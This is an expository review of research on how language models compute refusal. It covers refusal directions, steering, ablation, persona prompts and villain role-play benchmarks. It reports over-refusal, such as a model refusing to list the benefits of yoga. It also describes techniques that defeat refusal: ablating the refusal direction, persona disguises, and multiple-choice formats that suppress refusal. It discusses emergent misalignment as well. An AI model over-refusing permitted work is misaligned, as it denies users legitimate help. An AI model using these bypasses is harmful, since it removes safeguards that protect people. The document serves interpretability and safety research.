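# Whether refusal in language models reflects surface prompting or internal representations

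## The question, and how a model's character can be changed

In a language model trained to act as an assistant, refusal means declining a request. Developers train assistants to refuse requests for harmful help, and this training also affects fiction, where a person may want only a convincing character. Suppose a novelist asks a model to speak as a con artist who is talking a widower out of his savings. The model may decline, or it may offer something harmless instead, such as a list of the warning signs of fraud. It may play the part weakly, as a swindler who blusters and fools nobody, or start well and then break character to remark that fraud is a crime. Or it may play the part fully, with all the charm and lying the scene calls for.

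Researchers can move a model from one of these outcomes to another by describing the character in the prompt, training the model further, or altering the numbers inside it while it runs. These methods give different results, and the differences are evidence about whether refusal training taught the model to react to certain words, to check requests internally, or to be a character who does not do such things.

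### What counts as a refusal

A reply counts as a refusal only if it declines the request. A reply that offers something harmless instead is a redirection, and one that leaves the fiction is a break of character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how well models keep to an assigned role, counts a reply as a clear breach if it mentions the prompt, the model's safety rules or the fact that the scene is a game. Its rubric for an antagonist also covers milder failures, such as showing sincere sympathy for the other players or switching from opposing them to advising them.

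Weak portrayal is harder to identify, because the model has complied but plays the part badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured it with 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels ranging from paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. A language model read each performance, listed whatever did not fit the character's traits and rated the severity of each fault from 1 to 5. The score starts at 5. It falls by half the sum of the severities and by a tenth of the highest one, and rises by 0.15 for each turn of dialogue to avoid penalizing long scenes. The average across models was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, and were often openly aggressive when the part called for cunning. A con artist is therefore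 among the hardest roles for an assistant to play.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in experiments on refusal, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network (the MLP) processes the result, and the layer adds both contributions to the vector. The vectors at each stage are the model's activations. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, the numbers that govern all these operations, change only during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

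Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model has to represent what characters know and want in order to continue a story about, for example, a woman who asks a friend to recommend her for a job he wants himself. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant, including examples of refusals, to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The result is the default assistant, the helpful, honest and harmless character that the model presents when nobody asks for another.

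### Three ways to change the character

A persona prompt is text that describes the character a model should play, including its name, history, manner of speaking and values. It usually sits in the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation. A persona prompt changes the model's input but not its weights or the procedure that turns text into activations and activations into words. If the developer deletes the prompt, the default assistant returns.

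Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, not the text of the conversation, so the new behaviour needs no prompt and lasts until someone trains the model again. Fine-tuning that aims to make a persona the model's default is called character training.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or input text. The experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations at one or more layers, and the model continues computing from the altered values. This requires access to the model's internals. The effect on the activations ends when the experimenter stops adding the vector, but any words the model has already produced stay in the conversation.

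### Directions, steering and ablation

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, write steering in its standard form:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength of the steering. If v points towards refusal, a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it towards complying.

Experimenters usually find v by taking a difference of means. They collect activations on two sets of inputs, average each set and subtract one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used harmful and harmless instructions to find the refusal direction this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

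For example, if each activation had only two numbers, two requests that the model refuses might give (5, 6) and (7, 4), whose mean is (6, 5). Two that it answers might give (2, 2) and (4, 0), whose mean is (3, 1). The difference of the means is v = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with v̂ gives its position along this direction, which is 7.6 for the refused mean and 2.6 for the answered mean.

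Suppose a new request has the activation h = (5, 5). Its position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so it resembles the refused requests. Steering with α = −1 gives (5, 5) − (3, 4) = (2, 1), which has position 2, among the positions of the answered requests.

Ablation removes the component along the direction altogether:

h' = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Ablating (5, 5) gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose position along v is 0. Ablating (2, 1), which starts at position 2, gives the same result, so two inputs that differed only along v have become identical. Steering would have moved both by the same amount and kept the gap between them. Ablation therefore tests whether a behaviour depends on the information along a direction, while steering tests whether a shift along that direction is enough to change the behaviour.

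A difference of means picks up everything that separates the two sets, including topic, length and tone. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, reduced this problem by appending either a harm word or a neutral word of matched length to the same prompt, so that the prompt cancels in the subtraction. They repeated this for 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, and tested the direction on prompts and words not used to compute it. As a control, they steered with random vectors of the same length, which changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

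### Probes and judges

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. In the example above, a probe could predict refusal whenever the position along v̂ exceeds 5.1, halfway between the two means. This rule sorts all four requests correctly. Real probes learn their weights from labelled examples. *UniSteer* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal, style and sentiment among the properties that researchers have located with probes and related methods.

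A successful probe shows that information is present in a representation, but not that the model uses it there. In one model, Zhang and colleagues used a word's representation outside any prompt to predict how far the word would push activations along their refusal-related direction. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual push. But the representation's own position along that direction had a correlation of at most 0.04 with the push. The network produced the shift later, after it had processed the word.

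Experimenters also need to label the replies. Arditi and colleagues searched them for stock phrases of apology and refusal, and also classified them with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. The phrase search catches memorised refusals but cannot distinguish a harmful answer from gibberish. A model judge can make that distinction, and the share of replies it labels harmful is the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. This rate can mislead when used alone. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant character. A standard harm judge gave it a seemingly safe score of 7%, even though the model had almost stopped refusing. When they sorted the replies into refusals, real compliance and degenerate text (incoherent or only partly harmful), they counted 42% compliance and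 56% degenerate text.

Model judges agree more on some labels than on others. For explicit refusal, Zhang and colleagues report a kappa (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect) of at least 0.96, both between judges and between repeated runs of one judge. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with a human on 250 ratings that included fidelity to a persona, and found a kappa of 0.65. Agreement with a human is a harder test than agreement between models, but it is also easier to tell whether a reply refuses than whether it fits a persona.

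### A prompt also acts on the activations

Whether refusal reflects surface prompting or internal representations is, taken literally, a false choice, since a prompt can reach the reply only through the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, make this exact. They run the same reply through the model twice, once after a prompt that contains the instruction and once after a prompt without it, and subtract. For each token i of the reply,

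hᵢ (with the instruction) = hᵢ (without it) + Δᵢ

so the instruction amounts to a steering vector Δᵢ at every token. It would reduce to the formula h + αv if all these vectors pointed the same way and had the same length. The lengths turn out to be very unequal. With an instruction to be sycophantic, the shift in Llama-3.2-3B was strong at some tokens and close to nothing at others. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a form of steering that works out a separate α for each token from the activation itself. It beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that the unevenness is part of why prompts work.

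A prompt can also change a model's activations by more than a plain shift. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images under two different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion, and looked for the simplest map from one set of activations to the other. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling accounted for much of the change, but only maps that also mix the dimensions came close to reproducing how the activations grouped the texts or images under the second instruction. The change was tiny in early layers and grew with depth. These instructions set tasks rather than characters, so a persona prompt may work differently, but adding a single vector probably only roughly reproduces what a prompt does.

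Surface cues and internal directions can be parts of one mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harm word to the end of harmful prompts that eight models had been answering, refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Steering against the internal direction they studied removed 41% to 92% of that rise, so much of the word's effect passed through that direction.

The remaining question is which representations an intervention changes, at what stage, and for how long. The stage matters because changes carry forward. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that text placed after a request and a vector added at the request's last token both alter what later tokens can attend to, and the words the model then produces become context for the rest of the reply. A prompt's effect can also fade while the prompt stays in place. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models the personas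 of eight fictional characters and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models became less faithful to their characters, and did so faster when the user brought practical tasks than when the user asked about the character's life. Their replies and their refusal of unsafe requests both drifted towards those of the same model with no persona.

### Three accounts of refusal training

On the habit account, refusal training teaches a model to open its reply with certain phrases when a request contains certain cues. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that two chat models began about 96% of their replies to harmful requests with a stock phrase, and that safety training had changed the models' predictions mostly in the first few tokens. They also found that the opening alone could produce much of the apparent safety.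 When they made a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training begin its replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

The cues that trigger refusal need not be harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm, for example by changing breaking into a filing cabinet to opening one legally. A model that had refused 4% of these harmless versions refused all of them after training on harmful examples alone, and 71% when the training also included ordinary requests. The further a paraphrase was from the training example, the less often the model refused it. Training on stock refusal phrases seems to make models rely more on superficial cues. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on a refusal statement followed by reasons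 relied on cues with little bearing on the content in about 90% of the cases inspected, while models trained on the reasons alone used meaningful content in over 97%.

According to the gate account, the model computes a separate internal refusal signal that determines whether it declines or answers, no matter which character is speaking. The main support comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found one direction in each of 13 chat models that sharply reduced refusal when ablated and made the model refuse harmless requests when added. If there is such a gate, its form depends on how developers train the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse by three methods on closely matched data and got a different refusal direction from each method. Training on written reasoning about why a request is harmful produced the most distinct direction.

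The trait account treats refusal as a trait of the model's character. Its fullest statement is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in February 2026, crediting many earlier writers. It holds that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that input. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained to insert security holes into code without being asked may later say it wants to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. The broad effect does not appear when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since following the request isn't evidence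 of malice.

By the same reasoning, the Assistant refuses to help with fraud because it is a character who would not help with fraud, whereas a con artist would have no objection. Later evidence supports the idea that what a model learns attaches to characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories adopted the more helpful character's habits in their default assistant, while personas set by a system prompt could pick up the habits of the unhelpful characters they resembled.

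Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they set out a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the underlying network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end is the operating-system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and all the aims belong to the characters. In an intermediate view, a simple learned mechanism called a "router" picks which character to present. Even under the operating-system view, post-training could add something like a content filter over everything the simulator produces, and that filter would function as a gate.

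Some of their observations suggest that post-training affects more than what the Assistant says. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. Although the Assistant was not the one speaking, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The pre-trained model typically gave the two sides nearly equal probabilities. Post-trained models also resist continuing extremely harmful text outside any dialogue, and a small share of their features are absent from the pre-trained model, including some that concern refusal. Marks and colleagues think that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other voices, but they do not regard the question as settled. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training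 might make future models less like characters.

The accounts lead to different expectations for each intervention.

| Account | Persona prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of output | Refusal follows the wording of the prompt and request more than the character's morals | Training on how replies open changes refusal and leaves most of the character alone | A vector matters mainly if it changes the first words of the reply |
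| Separate gate | The voice changes, and refusal of the same request stays about the same | Training can alter the gate and the character independently | The refusal direction works under every persona, and character directions barely affect refusal |
| Trait of the default assistant | Refusal weakens as another character takes over and returns as that character fades | Training on narrow conduct spreads to the whole character, refusal included | A move away from the default assistant changes voice, values and refusal together |

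The trait account does not give a single prediction about refusal during role-play. A persona prompt might replace the Assistant with a con artist, in which case refusal should disappear. Or the Assistant might remain and play the con artist, in which case its scruples could survive and lead it to refuse anyway. Marks and colleagues allow for both. A test of the account therefore needs to measure how far the persona has displaced the default assistant, for example by the model's position on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters.

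The other two accounts do not easily explain weak portrayal. A gate that chooses between declining and answering, or a habit of opening with an apology, gives no obvious reason for a model to play a villain but leave out all his guile. The scores from Yi and colleagues are also hard to explain on these accounts. The largest drop, 0.43 points, came between flawed but good characters and egoists, and scores fell only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. A check for harmful content should have affected the villains most. Selfishness is seldom dangerous, but it is very unlike the Assistant. This evidence is suggestive at most, because Yi and colleagues did not test the same models before refusal training. Some of the weakness may also come from lack of practice, since villains make up under 3% of the portrayals in the collection from which they drew their characters.

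## How a model computes a refusal

Most research on how models refuse builds on a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found the refusal direction in 13 chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. A chat model receives a conversation inside a template, a set of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The markers after the request are the last tokens the model processes before it replies, so Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal there. They computed a difference of means at every layer for each of these markers, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then tested the resulting vectors on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal.

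### Testing the refusal direction

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and rarely refused 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction removed many of these refusals, and adding it produced new ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a later replication in which ablation cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at zero.

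The experimenters kept the request the same and altered one component of the activations, so that component must have caused the change in the reply. The effect was also fairly narrow. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original result on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But scores fell by 1 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse. Preliminary experiments showed no change in the models' personality apart from refusal, as one would expect if refusal were separate from character.

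But a direction can pass both tests without fully explaining refusal. Removing it stops refusals and adding it causes them, but neither result shows what the direction responds to or whether other directions also control refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched for a vector that would pass, and they describe the result as an existence proof. There do seem to be other such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activation space, spanned by up to five perpendicular directions, in which every direction controls refusal.

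It was also unclear what the direction represented. In the data used to compute it, the harmful requests and the refused requests were nearly the same, so the difference of means could not separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Gemma's reply about yoga fits either reading, since it was a refusal that gave danger as the reason.

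### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the markers

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where models wrongly answer harmful requests or wrongly refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker after it. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request.

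The markers affect refusal even though they contain no information about the request. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form only when the model reaches the markers.

They then measured which group each mistake resembled, using the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For an activation h, the score was

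s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless requests)

A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group. At the last token of the request, most harmful requests that a model answered scored positive and most harmless ones that it refused scored negative, so the activations there tracked whether the request was harmful. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and the activations tracked whether the model was about to refuse.

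Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, refusal rates reached as high as 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A researcher who only counted refusals would therefore classify both as refusal directions.

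The reply inversion task separates a model's representation of harm from its tendency to refuse. Instead of carrying out a request, the model has to say whether the request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Strengthening the representation of harm should then produce "Certainly", while strengthening the tendency to refuse should still produce "No".

| Vector added to a harmless request | Reply to the request | Reply to the question about harm |
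|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Tends to refuse | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

The opposite interventions gave matching results. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from a harmful request made the model say "No", as if the request were harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement of harm, because a vector that only makes the word "No" more likely would produce the same answer whatever the model had computed about harm.

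The result has also held up better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, steered two newer models along a harm direction and counted reversed judgements. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33% of the replies flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did under a stricter test that matched the size of the push and compared it with a random vector.

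The separation also depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and nearly independent in the late ones. It found the same general structure in five model families.

### What the refusal signal depends on

Models represent more about right and wrong than harmfulness, but OLMo-3-7B's refusals evidently did not use all of this information. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by copying parts of the activations from one request into a closely matched request that called for the opposite moral judgement. Copying only the 16 main directions of the model's moral representation reproduced 66% of a full copy's effect on moral judgement, but just 24% of its effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced about as much of the effect on refusal as copying all 16.

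In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the same kind of copying reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly. Ablating refusal also cut the accuracy of Llama's moral judgement from 75% to 60%, whereas OLMo's judgement barely changed. This contrast is tentative because the OLMo experiment used 42 pairs of requests, the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test of harmful intent.

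OLMo's developer publishes copies of the model from many points in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace where each representation came from. The moral representation formed during pre-training, and post-training rotated it once without rebuilding it. The refusal direction was largely new. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the pre-trained model was 0.155, which is above chance but far from a match. In this model, at least, refusal training added a mechanism on top of an existing understanding of harm.

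### Different kinds of refusal

Researchers usually study refusal with dangerous requests, but assistants also decline questions that are incomplete, tasks they lack the tools for, and questions that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Refusals on grounds of safety or policy formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or abilities formed another. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are similar across types of danger, since those refusals all belong to the safety cluster.

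Adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often a model refused. At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, each one made the model refuse over 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. Such high rates would hide most differences, but the directions also had similar effects at lower strengths. They differed in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, the one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions led to warnings about harm or the law.

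The differences were clearer under ablation. After Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. On a mixed set of refused requests, ablating a direction computed from a single category usually removed fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while ablating one computed from all 11 categories removed 70% to 87%.

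Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, to look for features shared by different kinds of refusal. Some features appeared in every kind, and many others appeared in only one or a few. This explains how one vector can control refusal even though refusals differ. Pushing on the shared features changes whether the model declines, while the other features shape what it says when it declines. Controlling refusal with one vector is therefore poor evidence that there is only one kind of refusal.

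### Refusal across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. Ablating the refusal direction computed in English increased compliance with harmful requests in every language they tried. Ablating directions computed in German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in most other languages. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. These results are evidence against refusal being a memorised link between certain English words and an English apology, because a direction computed in English should then have little effect in a language like Thai.

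This is strong evidence that specific words alone do not trigger refusal, because Thai and German requests share neither words nor script. It does not rule out a crude trigger based on topic. The requests were translations of the same English originals, so a model that reacted to any mention of weapons, in any language, could give the same results.

Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the activations, where harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English, although the refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B worked less well in Yoruba than in other languages, lowering compliance only from 58% to 28%.

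In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) give a somewhat different explanation for Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. In its middle layers, the harm direction in English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the harm directions in five Indian languages. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and grew much larger in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages but fails later, when it has to turn that detection into a refusal.

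In one model, refusal builds up as the reply unfolds. Researchers took harmful requests that the model had wrongly answered and added the harm direction, a vector that represents harmfulness, to the model's activations. When they added it in a single pass, its effect faded within about two layers. When they added it at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of equal length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases.

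The two explanations are partly compatible, since Sarvam's harm signal was also weaker in the Indian languages than in English. Some of the sharing between languages may come from English, because Sarvam wrote 90% to 95% of its preliminary reasoning in English script even when it replied in an Indian language.

### When the form of the answer suppresses refusal

Other evidence shows that refusal can depend heavily on a question's form even when its content stays the same. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question in its original form and as an open question without the answer options. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused most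 of the time in open form. How often Llama refused the open version was not significantly related to whether it knew the right answer.

The instruction to reply with a single letter reduced refusal, while the list of options made little difference. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that it would begin with its typical refusal word was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options but not the instruction. Adding the instruction lowered the probability to about 0.05. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

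Part of the drop occurs because the model is following an instruction to write only one letter, which leaves little room for an apology. But the refusal signal inside Llama was also weaker. In a middle layer, the activations had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when these questions were open-ended, but below 0.04 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads (parallel units within the attention steps) that contributed most to the choice of letter, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This increase supports their explanation but leaves most of the suppression unexplained. In Qwen3-8B, the refusal signal dropped only weakly, and disabling heads did not restore refusal.

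Refusal in Llama is therefore both internal and sensitive to form, because changing the required format changes the internal signal. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure harmfulness separately, so it is unclear whether the model still represented the questions as dangerous.

### How far into a reply refusal training reaches

The best-known evidence for surface dependence is the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a reply. Their explanation was that people who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then turn it into a refusal. Reinforcement learning leaves the same gap, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would need to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that each word of a refusal makes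 the following ones easier to predict, so training has little to correct in the later words.

These explanations concern how developers train models, and later work suggests that the depth of the effect depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the reply by training on replies that start harmfully and then recover. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 under the baseline method and 9.0 when training followed a staged order. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model write an assessment of the request before committing to a decision, and the effect of training then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

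Even if refusal mostly affects the first words of a reply, the model may still represent harmfulness later on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted again partway through a reply. The activations at that marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones, more strongly the later it appeared. The ordinary tokens of the reply carried much less of this signal, and models also refused more often after the marker reappeared. The models therefore had the information needed to refuse late in a reply but made little use of it without the marker. Zhao and colleagues similarly saw refusals drop when they removed the markers.

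Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that fixing the chain of thought made the final decision much more predictable, so the reasoning influences refusal. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. Ablating a refusal direction suppressed refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models and damaged other abilities more.

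Studies disagree about when reasoning models decide whether to refuse, and the timing probably varies. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), activations at the first token of reasoning already separate the requests a model will refuse from those it will answer. The separation shrinks in the middle of the reasoning and recovers towards the end. The early signal can still be overridden. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reasoning that argued for the opposite decision, the model refused all 7 harmless requests and answered 6 of 10 harmful ones. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that some models keep a strong refusal signal throughout their reasoning but lose it at the markers just before the answer. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no such drop.

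### Registering harm without refusing

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a model should sometimes register harm and comply anyway. Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens by classifying requests using only the harm signal. This method correctly classified 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered, compared with 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama-2 had therefore registered the harm in nearly all of these failures, while the method missed a large share of them in the other two models. Most of the harmless requests that the models had refused were also registered as harmless, with between 78.5% and 100% classified correctly.

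When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests as well. But the harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed, and neither did the representation of refusal. The training seems to have altered mainly how the models turned these signals into replies.

Chua and colleagues studied disguised harmful requests that models had answered. Some disguises suppressed the harm signal while the model processed the request. Others, including one that used a persona, left the harm signal active but suppressed refusal. While the model was producing the harmful text, the harm signal appeared even where it had been absent before. This may only mean that the activations reflect the harmful text, and it does not show that the model judged its own reply to be wrong. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to activate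 harm and refusal together, the average unsafe-response rate under such disguises fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than before.

When a model refuses less often during role-play, the number of refusals doesn't show why. The role-play may have changed how the model detects harm, weakened the link between detecting harm and refusing, or changed only how the reply begins.

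## What persona prompts change

A persona prompt consists of ordinary tokens at the start of the conversation. Every later token can attend to them, so a description of a retired sea captain changes the probabilities of all the words that follow. Post-training teaches the model to treat that description as an instruction, but it also teaches the model to usually speak as the default assistant, and the two characters can influence a reply in conflicting ways.

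A model can follow a persona prompt closely in voice but hardly at all in values. If the persona is a con artist, his voice is his vocabulary, manner and life story. A helpful assistant can supply all of these, so the persona and the assistant seldom conflict over voice. His values are what he wants and what he will do to get it, and they show in whether the lies he tells a widower are convincing.

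A convincing performance doesn't show that the model has adopted the persona's values. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceiver may have no deceptive intent of its own. Two personas can also hold opposite beliefs, so *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines lying by what the default assistant believes.

Models differ greatly in how readily they play dishonest roles. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each of 35 roles and asked the same 30 questions under each prompt. A language model then judged how clearly each reply played the role. The table gives the share of replies it judged fully in role.

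| Type of role | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, such as a spin doctor | 58% | 15% | 73% | 97% |
| Honest, such as a whistleblower | 74% | 52% | 85% | 99% |
| Falsely claims not to know things | 78% | 10% | 54% | 96% |
| Candid about what it knows | 54% | 22% | 53% | 89% |

In the first two rows, all four models played the deceptive roles less reliably than the honest ones. But dishonesty is at most one of several things that make a role hard. Llama and Gemma were better at feigning ignorance than at being candid about what they knew, and individual roles also varied widely. Out of 150 replies for each role, Llama fully played a deceptive gatekeeper in 126, a cover-up operator in 47 and an honest fact checker in 48.

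### Villains in the Moral RolePlay benchmark

The largest test of immoral characters is Moral RolePlay, the benchmark Yi and colleagues used for the villain scores they published in November 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the moral level and personality of each character in a collection of scenes from fiction, choosing from 77 traits. They defined egoists as characters who put their own interests first without being malicious, and villains as those who set out to do harm. They drew the 800 test characters from the full collection of 54,591 portrayals.

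Each model received a character profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Yi and colleagues framed the task as a performance so that low scores would reflect poor acting more than unwillingness to address the subject. They tested 18 models or model settings that were leading in late 2025, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models' villain scores averaged 2.62 and ranged from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6.

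The decline from paragons to villains did not depend on small changes to the set-up. Villains scored 2.61 when the model was told that it was the character and 2.60 when it was told that it was playing the character. In the seven models that could run with or without written reasoning, villains scored 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties for characters with each trait. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Among villains, the negative traits with the highest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceitfulness (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), while manipulativeness (3.39) and cruelty (3.33) had lower ones. They conclude that models fail at the traits that most contradict an honest and helpful assistant.

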